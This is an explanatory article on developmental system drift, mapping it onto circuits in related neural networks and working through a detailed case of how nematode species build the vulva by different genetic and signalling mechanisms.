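# Developmental system drift and the comparison of mechanisms across neural networks

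## What developmental system drift is and how it maps onto neural networks

Developmental system drift, which many authors shorten to system drift, is divergence in the genetic basis of a trait that related species have kept. Two species inherit a body part from a common ancestor and it stays recognisably the same in both, but the genes that build it, or how those genes interact, come to differ. Biologists have documented this in the nematode vulva, vertebrate segmentation and early fly development, as well as in plants and yeast.

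Biologists usually expected a trait that stays the same to rest on a mechanism that stays the same, because keeping a complex solution is simpler than inventing it again. True and Haag (2001), in *Developmental system drift and flexibility in evolutionary trajectories*, called this the "if it ain't broke, don't fix it" maxim, collected cases that violate it, and named the pattern developmental system drift. McColgan and DiFrisco (2024), in *Understanding developmental system drift*, quote the embryologist Gavin de Beer, who had already written in 1938 that the group of genes controlling a structure might over time lose most or all of its original members.

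The expectation matters because biologists study a handful of species closely and apply the findings to the rest. Researchers do something similar with neural networks when they work out how one model produces a behaviour and assume the next version produces it the same way.

### Genes and gene regulatory networks

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. The cells of one body carry essentially the same genes but differ in which ones they use, or express, how strongly and when. Regulatory DNA, which does not itself code for protein, controls much of this expression. Proteins called transcription factors bind to it and raise or lower a gene's activity. An enhancer is a compact piece of regulatory DNA that acts in a particular tissue at a particular time. True and Haag describe a well-mapped enhancer in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that controls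 just one of the seven stripes in which the young embryo expresses the gene *even-skipped*. It is 480 DNA letters long and has twelve known binding sites, six for activating factors and six for repressing ones.

Transcription factors are products of genes, so genes switch one another on and off. A set of genes connected in this way is a gene regulatory network. For most traits in this literature, that network is the mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that produce the function.

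Natural selection often keeps a trait near an intermediate best value by removing individuals that depart from it in either direction, which is called stabilising selection. It acts on the trait, and differently wired networks can usually produce the same trait. For example, four transcription factors have kept their functions in the livers of humans and mice, but McColgan and DiFrisco report a comparison in which 41 to 89 per cent of the promoters (the regulatory DNA where the reading of a gene begins) that one of these factors bound in one species were not bound by the same factor in the other. A binding site implicated in human diabetes is missing from the corresponding stretch of mouse DNA.

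### What counts as system drift

Developmental system drift is easily confused with genetic drift, the random change in the frequencies of gene variants that occurs because each generation inherits a finite sample from the one before. Genetic drift happens within a population and does not require any trait to stay constant. True and Haag chose the word "drift" because they thought chance, not selection, determines the details of how a developmental system changes, though elsewhere in the same paper they allow that selection differing between species may often drive the process. McColgan and DiFrisco use the term for a change in mechanism, whatever its cause, and hold that mutation, genetic drift and selection can all contribute.

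System drift also differs from robustness, the stability of a function under changes to parts of its mechanism. A researcher can measure robustness in a single organism, but must compare at least two lineages to see system drift, because drift is a historical outcome. A robust network may never undergo the changes it could tolerate. Drift can also occur in a fragile network if a second change repairs the damage done by the first, which biologists call compensation.

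The trait has to be homologous, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Convergent traits, which are similar but evolved independently, do not qualify, because nobody expects them to share a genetic basis. In *Heliconius* butterflies, whether a genetic difference counts as system drift depends on which trait is being compared. Two species independently evolved matching warning colours on their wings, so the genetic differences behind those patterns are not system drift. Both species also inherited a gene called *optix* that produces red colouring. McColgan and DiFrisco do count the considerable divergence in its regulation as system drift, because the gene's role has stayed the same.

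They divide drift into two kinds. Qualitative drift changes which genes are involved. In *Drosophila*, the gene *Sex-lethal* is active in embryos with two X chromosomes and triggers female development. The housefly has the same gene, and its protein is 83 per cent identical, but True and Haag report that both sexes of housefly express it alike and that a different gene, *F*, appears to be the switch. Quantitative drift keeps the same genes but changes how strongly or when they act. *D. melanogaster* and the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita* both use gap genes, which divide the early embryo into broad regions. The two flies express these genes differently at first but reach very similar patterns by the time the embryo begins to fold into layers. This quantitative change compensates for a qualitative one upstream, in what the mother supplies to the egg. McColgan and DiFrisco expect most real cases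 to involve both kinds of drift.

### Circuits and model families

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. They start out random, and training adjusts them in a very large number of small steps. For a language model, each step nudges the weights in a direction that reduces the error in predicting the next word of some text. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent. The random starting point is called the seed. Two runs with different seeds may share a training recipe, but neither inherits trained weights from the other. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run.

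Most of today's language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of this work looks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that account for particular behaviours. The textbook example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". The model has to identify the name that occurs twice and supply the other one. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) cites earlier work that traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, to a circuit of 26 attention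 heads. Evidence for such claims comes largely from ablation, disabling a component to see what depends on it, as biologists do with a gene or a cell.

Models can also descend from other models. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a base model, which has had long general training, and continues training on narrower data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents these relationships as a tree. The root is a model that was not itself produced by fine-tuning, and every other model has exactly one parent, whose weights were the starting point for its own training. Researchers who try to detect such relationships call them neural lineage, neural phylogeny or, as in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), model lineage. The term "model lineage" can easily be extended to the successive checkpoints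 of one training run. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and found that a single IBM base model had 146 descendants over five generations.

Interpretability researchers have made a similar assumption. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists among the field's main assumptions that features (the properties of an input that a network represents internally) and circuits are universal across models. This is a stronger claim than the biologists' one, since it covers models with no common ancestor. The evidence for it has been limited because, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically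 does not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, under another seed or earlier in training. The assumption may also fail within a single training run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) cites studies of small models which suggest that a mechanism can change abruptly while outward behaviour stays the same.

Neuroscience has a similar-sounding term, representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines it as change in the neural representation of a task without change in performance. It resembles system drift, but it concerns patterns of activity in one brain or network over time and does not require two descendants of a common ancestor.

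### Biological analogies already in use

In 2021, Chris Olah, whose work with colleagues started the circuits programme, published a list of comparisons titled *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*. In it, he likens the recurrence of the same features and circuits in separately trained networks to convergent evolution, as when dolphins and bats each evolved echolocation. He cautions that the familiar examples of convergence are capabilities, whereas a recurring feature is internal, more like two lineages evolving the same chemical. A recurring circuit is more specific still, and he compares it to the same mutation arising independently several times. Olah called the piece a rough note and described himself as a lay person in biology.

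Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, takes a different lesson from evolution. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, criticises the habit of explaining a finished network without looking at how it developed. She grants that gradient descent is "not literally biological evolution", but argues that a trained network may contain leftovers, as the human body contains a tailbone, and that an analyst who sees only the final state can mistake a leftover for a working part. She recommends repeating the analysis on several intermediate checkpoints.

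She gave an example in a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, and these neurons look essential. But when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, cite later work that explains the neurons as a remnant of early training.

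Neither Olah nor Saphra draws the analogy with system drift in these pieces. Olah discusses sameness without shared descent, and Saphra discusses the history of one model, although her argument gives a reason to expect that history has lasting effects on mechanism. Laufer and colleagues come closer to comparing relatives. They treat fine-tuned models as offspring and measure how much family members resemble one another, but they track only traits recorded in the models' documentation, such as licence, language and task, and have no data on internal mechanisms.

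Schiffman explicitly compares the differences between trained transformers to drift in a gene network whose wiring changes while its output stays the same. He came to the analogy from biology, where *System drift and speciation* (Schiffman and Ralph, 2021) had used a mathematical model of gene networks to show that many different networks can respond identically to every possible input. In later work, he trained three small transformers from different seeds on the same simple prediction task. All three came close to the best achievable accuracy, but their weights had almost nothing in common. In each transformer, he isolated a three-dimensional pattern of activity that was necessary and sufficient for the task. The three patterns lay in nearly perpendicular directions within their networks but carried almost exactly the same information.

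Models trained from different seeds resemble developmental system drift in that different mechanisms can perform the same function. But they don't meet McColgan and DiFrisco's criterion, because they inherit no trained weights from a common ancestor. Any similarity in how they solve the task is therefore convergence, and any difference may have been there from the start. A true case of system drift requires models from the same lineage.

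### The proposed correspondence

With that restriction, the two vocabularies line up as follows. The pairing is a proposal, and each row could fail.

| Biology | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Species | Model |
| Common ancestor | Shared base weights |
| Trait | Behaviour on a stated set of inputs |
| Gene regulatory network | Circuit |
| Mutation and selection | Training |

In the row for traits, "the same" means different things for organisms and networks. A biologist can call an arm and a wing the same part, the tetrapod forelimb, although they do different jobs, because homology depends on descent and does not require the same function. A behaviour is only what the model does with certain inputs, and two models that agree on one set of inputs may disagree on another. This is why the network entry includes the words "on a stated set of inputs", which have no counterpart in the biological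 entry.

Genes and circuits are not an exact match either. A gene regulatory network builds a body, which then carries out the organism's functions. A descendant neural network inherits weights and also computes with them, so there is no separate stage of development in which drift could go unnoticed. The pairing is also unsettled in Olah's note, which matches weights to DNA in one analogy and, with a question mark, to the body in another. It matches genes to neurons in one place and to features in another.

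Training is where the analogy with evolution is weakest. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection sorts them afterwards, whereas gradient descent calculates which change would help and makes it. Laufer and colleagues found signs of this directedness even in their documentation data, where two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. We would expect the reverse in ordinary asexual reproduction. Stabilising selection has a counterpart only if later training still penalises a model for losing the behaviour in question. Fine-tuning a model on legal documents, for example, may do nothing to protect its arithmetic, and if the arithmetic survives, that may be because the weights behind it hardly changed.

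Both fields therefore need to determine whether the mechanism behind a function shared by two related systems has changed since the systems diverged. This requires deciding beforehand what would count as the same mechanism, then intervening on both systems. Matching outputs can't answer the question, because they are the starting point of the comparison. A list of shared parts isn't enough either. For example, the housefly has a nearly intact *Sex-lethal* protein but uses a different switch to determine sex.

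## A worked case: how nematode species build the same vulva differently

Since the 1990s, biologists have been intervening on the vulva in related nematode species and comparing the results. Nematodes are roundworms, and the vulva is the opening through which a female or hermaphrodite mates and lays eggs. The reference species is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which Sydney Brenner chose in the 1960s for genetic work on development. A hermaphrodite without a vulva can still reproduce because it fertilises its own eggs, which hatch inside it and fill its body with larvae. Researchers can therefore spot vulva mutants easily under a microscope and keep breeding them.

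### The pattern that the species share

The vulva develops from a row of twelve epidermal cells along the worm's belly, numbered P1.p to P12.p from head to tail. (The ".p" marks the posterior daughter of an earlier cell.) In *C. elegans*, the six cells from P3.p to P8.p are competent, meaning they can form vulval tissue, but normally only P5.p, P6.p and P7.p do. P6.p takes the primary fate and produces eight cells of the inner vulva. P5.p and P7.p take the secondary fate and produce seven cells each, which form the outer vulva. The other three competent cells take the tertiary fate. They typically divide once and merge with the surrounding epidermis, a single large cell with many nuclei. *The Signaling Network Controlling C. elegans Vulval Cell Fate Patterning* (Shin and Reiner, 2018) puts the accuracy of this pattern at 99.8 per cent.

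The conserved function in this case is the secondary-primary-secondary sequence in the middle of the pattern. In *Trends, Stasis, and Drift in the Evolution of Nematode Vulva Development*, Kiontke, Barrière and colleagues (2007) compared 51 species of rhabditids, the nematode group that includes *C. elegans*, and found the same three fates in the same three cells in all of them. The finished organs differ in detail. In *Pristionchus pacificus*, for instance, P6.p leaves six descendants and the vulva opens as a round pore, whereas *C. elegans* has eight descendants and a slit. Outside the rhabditids, the pattern itself changes. In the Cephalobina, four cells form the vulva, and its centre lies between P6.p and P7.p.

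### How *C. elegans* produces the pattern

Induction, the signalling that commits cells to form the vulva, takes place in the third of the worm's four larval stages. A single cell of the gonad, the anchor cell, lies next to P6.p and releases the protein LIN-3, the worm's version of epidermal growth factor (EGF). EGF is one of a small set of signals that animals use repeatedly during development. (Worm geneticists write the gene in italics, *lin-3*, and its protein in capitals.)

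P6.p, the nearest precursor cell, receives the most LIN-3. LIN-3 binds a receptor on the cell's surface, and the receptor activates a switch protein called Ras. Ras starts a chain of three enzymes, each activating the next. The last enzyme changes which genes the cell uses, and P6.p takes the primary fate.

P6.p now signals to its neighbours, P5.p and P7.p, by making proteins of the Delta family, which activate a receptor called Notch on both cells. Notch promotes the secondary fate in both and blocks the primary fate, partly by switching on an enzyme that shuts down the Ras chain. P6.p meanwhile takes in and destroys its own Notch receptors, which keeps it from becoming secondary.

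For 16 years biologists could not reconcile two accounts of how P5.p and P7.p become secondary. When researchers killed all but one of the precursor cells, the survivor became primary if it was close to the anchor cell and often secondary if it was farther away, which suggested that the dose of LIN-3 determines a cell's fate. However, worms whose P5.p and P7.p lacked a working LIN-3 receptor still formed a normal vulva as long as P6.p had one, so the signal from P6.p was enough to make its neighbours secondary. Shin and Reiner report that Ras can also act through a different partner protein that supports the secondary fate. They think the two routes work together, though nobody yet knows what makes Ras switch partners. *C. elegans* therefore has more than one way to make a secondary cell, and a related species could depend on the same routes in different proportions.

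Wnt, another widely used signal, acts at several points, and Félix lists four in *An inversion in the wiring of an intercellular signal*. Before induction, Wnt keeps the gene *lin-39* active in the precursor cells, which stops them from merging with the epidermis too early. It later helps cells take a vulval fate, sets the direction in which the descendants of P7.p divide, and contributes to the fates of P6.p's granddaughters. Its contribution to induction is hard to measure because a mutation that weakens Wnt also affects whether the cells are competent to be induced. Shin and Reiner consider the matter unsettled.

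### Killing the anchor cell at different times

Researchers can use a laser to kill a single cell in a living larva. If they kill the *C. elegans* anchor cell before the third larval stage, all the precursor cells take the tertiary fate and no vulva forms. But if they wait until P6.p is dividing, the worm usually still produces the normal pattern.

*Oscheius tipulae*, a rhabditid that lives in the same habitats as *C. elegans*, responds differently when researchers kill its anchor cell at an intermediate time. P5.p, P6.p and P7.p all take the secondary fate. By then, P6.p has received enough signal to become vulval but not enough to become primary. In an intact worm, the anchor cell induces the primary fate in P6.p's daughters after P6.p divides. This process, called two-step induction, is not apparent from comparing undisturbed adults of the two species.

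The name may make the process sound more divided than it is. Vargas-Velazquez, Besnard and Félix (2019), in *Necessity and Contingency in Developmental Genetic Screens*, point out that the gonad may signal continuously even though researchers can tell two steps apart. Félix (2007), in *Cryptic quantitative evolution of the vulva intercellular signaling network in Caenorhabditis*, cautions that a cell that loses its signal through any ablation continues to develop, so its final fate need not be a state it passes through in an intact worm.

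Kiontke and colleagues placed the ablation results on a family tree of the rhabditids. Most species need the late signal from the anchor cell, and early specification of the primary fate evolved only within the genus *Caenorhabditis*, so the best-studied species, *C. elegans*, is unusual. The first signal comes from the anchor cell alone in some species and from several cells of the gonad in others. In *Mesorhabditis* and its close relatives, whose vulva lies further towards the tail, the precursor cells form a vulva even after researchers remove the gonad.

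### Mutants of *Oscheius tipulae*

Ablations show when a cell is needed, but they don't identify the genes involved. Vargas-Velazquez and colleagues sequenced the genomes of a roughly twenty-year-old collection of *O. tipulae* mutants to find the damaged genes.

Only one mutant in the collection failed at induction. It was missing 191 DNA letters beside *lin-3*, in an enhancer that works in the anchor cell. The anchor cell made far less *lin-3* RNA than normal, while the gene stayed active in the throat and the germ line. To confirm the cause, the researchers used CRISPR gene editing to damage a single binding site inside the missing stretch. A deletion of 12 letters and an insertion of one letter each greatly reduced induction. The first *lin-3* mutant isolated in *C. elegans* has a mutation in the corresponding stretch of DNA. The two species have therefore kept the same signal from the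 same cell, controlled by the same region, even though they respond differently to ablation.

Mutations in the Wnt pathway had less familiar effects. In *O. tipulae* mutants with faults in a Wnt receptor or in a protein that processes Wnt signals, fewer precursor cells were competent, and the vulva often centred on P5.p instead of P6.p, a shift that is much rarer in *C. elegans*. Yet the five Wnt genes are active in much the same places in the larvae of both species. In animals with a mutation in *egl-20*, which codes for one of the Wnt signals, P8.p failed to divide in 30 per cent of *O. tipulae* and 1 per cent of *C. elegans*. The mutations themselves may partly explain this difference, because the one in *O. tipulae* cuts the protein short and the one in *C. elegans* only alters it.

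The most surprising mutants had too many vulval cells. In these worms, P4.p and P8.p often took the secondary fate, at rates of about 50 and 80 per cent in the strongest cases. The mutations were in the genes for a plexin and a semaphorin, a receptor and its signal best known for stopping growing nerve cells when they touch. No screen for vulva mutants in *C. elegans* had identified either gene.

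The existing *C. elegans* plexin mutants might have kept some working protein, which would have hidden the effect, so the researchers made *C. elegans* worms with no functional version of the protein. None of the 148 animals examined had extra vulval cells, and neither did worms that also lacked a second, related plexin. Measurements of cell position suggest why. In *O. tipulae* mutants, the precursor cells overlap sideways, which brings the outer ones closer to the anchor cell and presumably exposes them to more LIN-3. In *C. elegans* mutants, the row of cells is also disturbed, but the outer cells do not move closer. The proteins seem to keep the precursor cells in line in both species, but the species differ in what happens to cell fates when this fails.

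Most of the induction mutants in early *C. elegans* screens had faults in *lin-2*, *lin-7* or *lin-10*, whose proteins hold the LIN-3 receptor on the side of the cell facing the anchor cell. Researchers have not recovered mutants of these genes in *O. tipulae*, *P. pacificus* or *Caenorhabditis briggsae*. This is weak evidence of a difference, since the *O. tipulae* screen was not large enough to hit every relevant gene, and a mutation that kills the worm would not show up as a vulva defect.

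### Wnt signalling in *Pristionchus pacificus*

*P. pacificus* is a more distant relative of *C. elegans*. *Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk in Nematode Vulva Induction* (Wang and Sommer, 2011) cites an estimate that their last common ancestor lived 250 to 420 million years ago. In *P. pacificus*, P5.p, P6.p and P7.p take the usual fates, but mainly in response to Wnt.

The clearest evidence comes from *bar-1*, whose protein relays the Wnt signal inside the cell. Of 118 *P. pacificus* worms without a working *bar-1*, 99 per cent had no vulva. Their precursor cells looked like those of worms whose gonad researchers had removed. The genes upstream of *bar-1* can compensate for one another. Among worms with a mutation in the Wnt gene *mom-2*, 83 per cent had a normal vulva, as did 93 per cent of those with a mutation in the receptor gene *lin-18*. Only 2 per cent of worms with both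 mutations had a normal vulva, and none of those with a further mutation in *egl-20* did. MOM-2 comes from the anchor cell and EGL-20 from the tail, so signals reach the precursor cells from two directions.

Biologists first thought that Wnt signaling prevented vulva formation in *P. pacificus*, rather than promoting it. In 2005 Zheng, Messerschmidt, Jungblut and Sommer reported that worms with a damaged Wnt receptor, LIN-17, could form vulval tissue without a gonad. Wnt signals normally activate their receptors, so if losing the receptor allowed a vulva to form, Wnt apparently prevented one. Experiments that lowered the activity of other Wnt pathway genes, including *bar-1*, supported this conclusion, and Félix found the case very convincing in her commentary at the time. Completely deleting *bar-1* later gave the opposite result. Wang and Sommer propose that LIN-17 captures EGL-20 and keeps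 it from acting, so losing LIN-17 leaves more signal for LIN-18, the receptor that does transmit it. The original observation of LIN-17 mutants was sound, but its interpretation wrongly assumed that LIN-17 transmits the Wnt signal in this species as it usually does.

LIN-18 itself has changed. The *P. pacificus* version needs short binding motifs that are not known from the *C. elegans* version. Wang and Sommer found these motifs through a mutant in which a change of one DNA letter had removed the stop signal at the end of *lin-17*. The resulting protein was 17 amino acids longer and contained a new motif of this type. This gave the protein a new effect on cell fate, and P8.p formed vulval tissue in 96 per cent of 54 animals.

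Worms without *lin-39*, one of the Hox genes that help set the identity of body regions, lack a vulva in both *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus*, but for different reasons. In *C. elegans* the precursor cells merge with the epidermis before they can respond to any signal, while in *P. pacificus* they die. In *O. tipulae* mutants the cells lose their competence to respond, as in *C. elegans*, and *Genetic Control of Vulval Development in Caenorhabditis briggsae* (Sharanya, Thillainathan and colleagues, 2012) reports inappropriate fusion in that species too. The gene's later role may also have diverged. Félix notes that *lin-39* is a target of Wnt during induction in *C. elegans*, whereas in *P. pacificus* the central cells do not need it to take their fates once it has kept them alive.

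### Does one species use EGF and the other Wnt?

Reviews often condense this into a contrast between two species. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, for example, attributes vulva formation to EGF and Ras in *C. elegans* and to Wnt in *P. pacificus*. This fairly describes which signal does most of the inducing, but readers could wrongly conclude that each species uses only one of the two pathways.

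Vulval development depends on EGF signalling in several other nematodes besides *C. elegans*. *Evolution of New cis-Regulatory Motifs Required for Cell-Specific Gene Expression in Caenorhabditis* (Barkoulas, Vargas Velazquez and colleagues, 2016) reports that reducing *lin-3* activity caused fewer cells to take vulval fates in *C. briggsae* and *C. remanei*. A drug that blocks the enzyme chain downstream of Ras had the same effect in *C. angaria* and *C. afra*, as it had in earlier work on *O. tipulae*.

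Wnt likewise acts in all three of the main species. *O. tipulae* needs it for competence and for centring the vulva. In *C. elegans* it supports competence, and an ablation experiment by Félix suggests that it contributes to induction. When she killed the anchor cell in worms without *bar-1*, P6.p became secondary more often and primary less often than in worms with the gene.

The one remaining gap is whether EGF helps induce the vulva in *P. pacificus*. Barkoulas and colleagues describe induction there as thought to be independent of EGF, but this has not been shown conclusively. The first *C. elegans* screens missed the Wnt pathway entirely, so a supporting signal can easily go unnoticed.

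The contrast also doesn't show which species changed. *Toward Universal Forward Genetics* states that *O. tipulae* is more closely related to *C. elegans* than *P. pacificus* is. Since *O. tipulae* and several *Caenorhabditis* species all use EGF, their common ancestor probably did too. The older ancestor they share with *P. pacificus* could have used EGF, Wnt or both. Settling this would take signalling data from more distantly related species.

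### Differences within *Caenorhabditis*

Close relatives also show system drift. Félix killed the anchor cell in a range of *Caenorhabditis* species during the third larval stage. She recorded the fate of P6.p in worms ablated before this cell divided, excluding those in which no cell had become vulval. P6.p was most often primary in *C. elegans* (59 per cent of 33 worms), secondary in *C. briggsae* (72 per cent of 37) and tertiary in *C. remanei* (73 per cent of 37). Without ablation, all three species produce the same pattern.

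In *C. remanei*, P5.p and P7.p took the secondary fate even though P6.p, the cell between them, had not become vulval. Félix suspected that P6.p had received enough signal to induce its neighbours but too little to take a vulval fate itself. To test this, she killed P6.p along with the anchor cell. P5.p and P7.p then took vulval fates in only 36 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent when P6.p was present.

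When Félix slightly increased the amount of LIN-3 in *C. briggsae*, P5.p or P7.p became primary alongside P6.p. In *C. elegans*, this happens only at a higher dose. The *C. briggsae* version of *lin-3* did not have this effect when she put it into *C. elegans*, so the difference probably lies in how the precursor cells respond.

She then tried to reproduce the species differences by strengthening or weakening individual pathways. Weakening the Ras chain in *C. elegans* made its ablation results more like those of *C. briggsae*. Strengthening Notch moved them part of the way towards those of *C. remanei*, and extra LIN-3 made *C. briggsae* behave more like *C. elegans*. The mutations had almost no effect on the vulva of an undisturbed worm. These experiments show that modest changes in strength can produce such differences, but not that evolution made the same changes. A commentary, *Evolution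 and Development* (2007), described the results as possibly the earliest stages of system drift.

Some of the drift within the genus is qualitative. Sharanya and colleagues cite an experiment in which lowering the activity of *glp-1*, a gene for a second Notch-type receptor, produced extra vulval tissue in *C. briggsae* but not in *C. elegans*. This suggests that the gene has taken on a new role in one of the two species.

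Barkoulas and colleagues looked for changes in the DNA that controls *lin-3*. They counted *lin-3* RNA molecules in the anchor cell and found an average of 26.5 in *C. elegans* and 25 in *C. briggsae*. The numbers in *C. angaria* and *O. tipulae* were only slightly lower. This makes it less likely that *C. briggsae* transcribes *lin-3* less than *C. elegans* does, although RNA counts don't show how much protein a cell releases.

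The regulatory sites behind these similar numbers have changed considerably. *C. elegans* needs three binding sites to switch on *lin-3* in the anchor cell: two copies of a sequence called an E-box, and a site for a nuclear hormone receptor. With only one E-box left intact, *lin-3* was silent in the anchor cell and no vulva formed. *C. angaria* has only one E-box in this region and no hormone receptor site. Yet a stretch of 58 DNA letters from *C. angaria*, containing that single E-box, restored normal expression when it replaced the three sites in *C. elegans*. The stretch must contain something besides the E-box that makes the other sites unnecessary. Someone comparing only the known binding sites would have wrongly predicted that it could not work.

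### One network with different settings

Félix's results raise the question of whether the species need different networks or only different strengths within one network. Hoyos and colleagues (2011) addressed this with a mathematical model in *Quantitative variation in autocrine signaling and pathway crosstalk*. They fixed which components influence which others and varied only the parameters, which set how strong each influence is.

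The model includes a loop in which a precursor cell's own Delta signals activate its own Notch receptors. With this loop, the secondary fate depended on the dose of LIN-3 under some settings and on the signal from P6.p under others, matching the two rival accounts of *C. elegans*. The two mechanisms could also work together. Different settings of the same network reproduced the experimental results from *C. elegans*, *C. briggsae*, *C. remanei* and *C. brenneri*. Experiments in living worms confirmed some of the model's predictions, including differences between species in how an isolated precursor cell behaves.

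*Predicting Phenotypic Diversity and the Underlying Quantitative Molecular Transitions* describes an earlier, less successful model. Changing its parameters alone did not produce the three secondary cells that appear in *C. briggsae* when the signal is moderately reduced. The paper suggests that the differences between the two species might therefore not be purely quantitative. The later model's success shows that a network with a constant layout can account for the data if it includes the right connections. It doesn't establish that the real networks have the same layout, because a different wiring might fit the same results.

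### Changes across 51 species

Experiments on a few species can't show how often development has changed or in which direction. Kiontke and colleagues recorded more than 40 characteristics of vulva development, such as which cells can form the vulva, how they divide and where the inducing signal comes from. They built a family tree of the species from three genes and used it to work out the fewest changes that would explain the differences between them.

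They had enough information to trace 41 characters. Fifteen had not changed within the rhabditids. The other 26 had changed 92 times in total, although 37 changes would have been enough if each variant had arisen only once. Many variants had therefore evolved repeatedly, or had appeared and then reverted.

If these changes were random, they should run in all directions. Two characters, or possibly three, fit this pattern. One is how often P4.p and P8.p divide, which changed at least 11 times with no clear trend. These cells do not contribute to the vulva, so their divisions may matter little. The source of the inducing signal also moved back and forth. Twelve other characters showed a bias. Some of them never changed, such as which three cells form the vulva, and others changed mostly in one direction. For example, certain late divisions of the vulval cells disappeared 15 times and the posterior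 ovary disappeared six times, and neither ever returned.

Kiontke and colleagues concluded that selection or constraints on development account for most of the change, and chance for little of it. The word "drift" fits this conclusion poorly, but a bias in direction doesn't by itself prove selection, because mutation may produce some changes more readily than others. The best hint of selection in the survey is that different species came to have fewer competent cells than *C. elegans* by different means. In *C. briggsae*, P3.p merges early with the epidermis, while in the *P. pacificus* family, cells die.

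Braendle, Baer and Félix (2010), in *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space*, tested the contribution of mutation directly by examining *C. elegans* and *C. briggsae* lines that had accumulated mutations for about 250 generations with minimal selection. Some features of the vulval cells changed often and others almost never. The features that mutation altered most easily were also those that show evolutionary trends, which supports the view that part of the bias comes from mutation. The variation that mutation produces may differ between groups. *A broad mutational target explains a fast rate of phenotypic evolution* notes that the fate of P3.p is stable in *Oscheius*, where P4.p and P8.p vary extensively. The contribution of mutation is still an open question for other organs, and Kiontke, Kolysh and colleagues (2026) examine it in the tails of male nematodes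 in *Developmental constraints in the repeated evolution of male tail characters*.

The survey's count also measures system drift only indirectly, because it records changes in what cells do, while McColgan and DiFrisco reserve the term for changes in genes. On their view, an altered division pattern is a sign of genetic divergence, but the genes behind most of the 92 changes remain unidentified.

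The main interventions compare as follows, with *C. elegans* as the reference.

| Species | Perturbation | Result | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | Killing the anchor cell before P6.p divides | P6.p mostly primary, among worms with some vulval cells | Reference species |
| *C. briggsae* | Same ablation | P6.p mostly secondary | Primary fate needs more signal or a longer exposure |
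| *C. remanei* | Same ablation | P6.p mostly tertiary, its neighbours secondary | P6.p signals to its neighbours at a lower level of induction |
| *C. angaria* | Moving 58 DNA letters that control *lin-3* into *C. elegans* | Normal *lin-3* expression | One E-box is enough where *C. elegans* needs three sites |
| *O. tipulae* | Killing the anchor cell at an intermediate time | P5.p, P6.p and P7.p all secondary | Primary fate requires signalling after P6.p divides |
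| *O. tipulae* | Mutating the plexin or semaphorin gene | Extra secondary cells | Misplaced precursor cells lie closer to the anchor cell |
| *P. pacificus* | Deleting *bar-1* | No vulva in 99 per cent of worms | Wnt is the main inducing signal |
| *P. pacificus* | Mutating *lin-39* | No vulva | Precursor cells die instead of merging with the epidermis |
| *Mesorhabditis* group | Removing the gonad | Vulval tissue still forms | Induction does not depend on the gonad |

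## How a mechanism can change while its function stays the same

The nematode experiments show that mechanisms have diverged, but not how a species gets from one mechanism to another. Natural selection would have removed most worms with a defective vulva, so evolution must have passed through intermediates that still worked, or nearly did. Biologists describe two routes. In neutral drift, changes accumulate because they do not affect the trait. In compensatory drift, a change disturbs the trait and later changes restore it.

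### Neutral drift

The simplest case involves redundancy. Suppose an ancestral species has two mechanisms that can each produce a trait alone. A mutation that disables one of them has no visible effect, so selection does not remove it, and it can spread through the population by chance. The species then needs the remaining mechanism to produce the trait. McColgan and DiFrisco explain that if a sister species happens to lose the other mechanism instead, both species keep the trait but no longer produce it in the same way.

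A mechanism can change while keeping its function even if the species has no complete spare, because many genes have stretches of regulatory DNA with overlapping effects. A mutation in an enhancer also tends to affect only some tissues, while a mutation in the coding sequence alters the protein wherever cells make it. McColgan and DiFrisco therefore expect regulatory DNA to drift more readily than proteins. They add that mildly harmful mutations can spread when selection is too weak to remove them. Selection is weaker in small populations, so neutral drift should be faster there.

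Most of the evidence that gene networks can drift in this way comes from models, but *Environment-dependent epistasis increases phenotypic diversity in gene regulatory networks* (2023) reports experiments on synthetic networks. The experiments confirmed that mutation and recombination can alter a network's components without changing the pattern of gene expression it produces.

Neutral drift is possible only if many versions of a mechanism work equally well. A well-known demonstration involves the pyloric rhythm of crabs and lobsters, in which a few types of neuron in the stomach's nervous system fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells. Very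 different settings could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports similar variety in another model. Among circuits chosen because their rhythms had similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of the allowed values.

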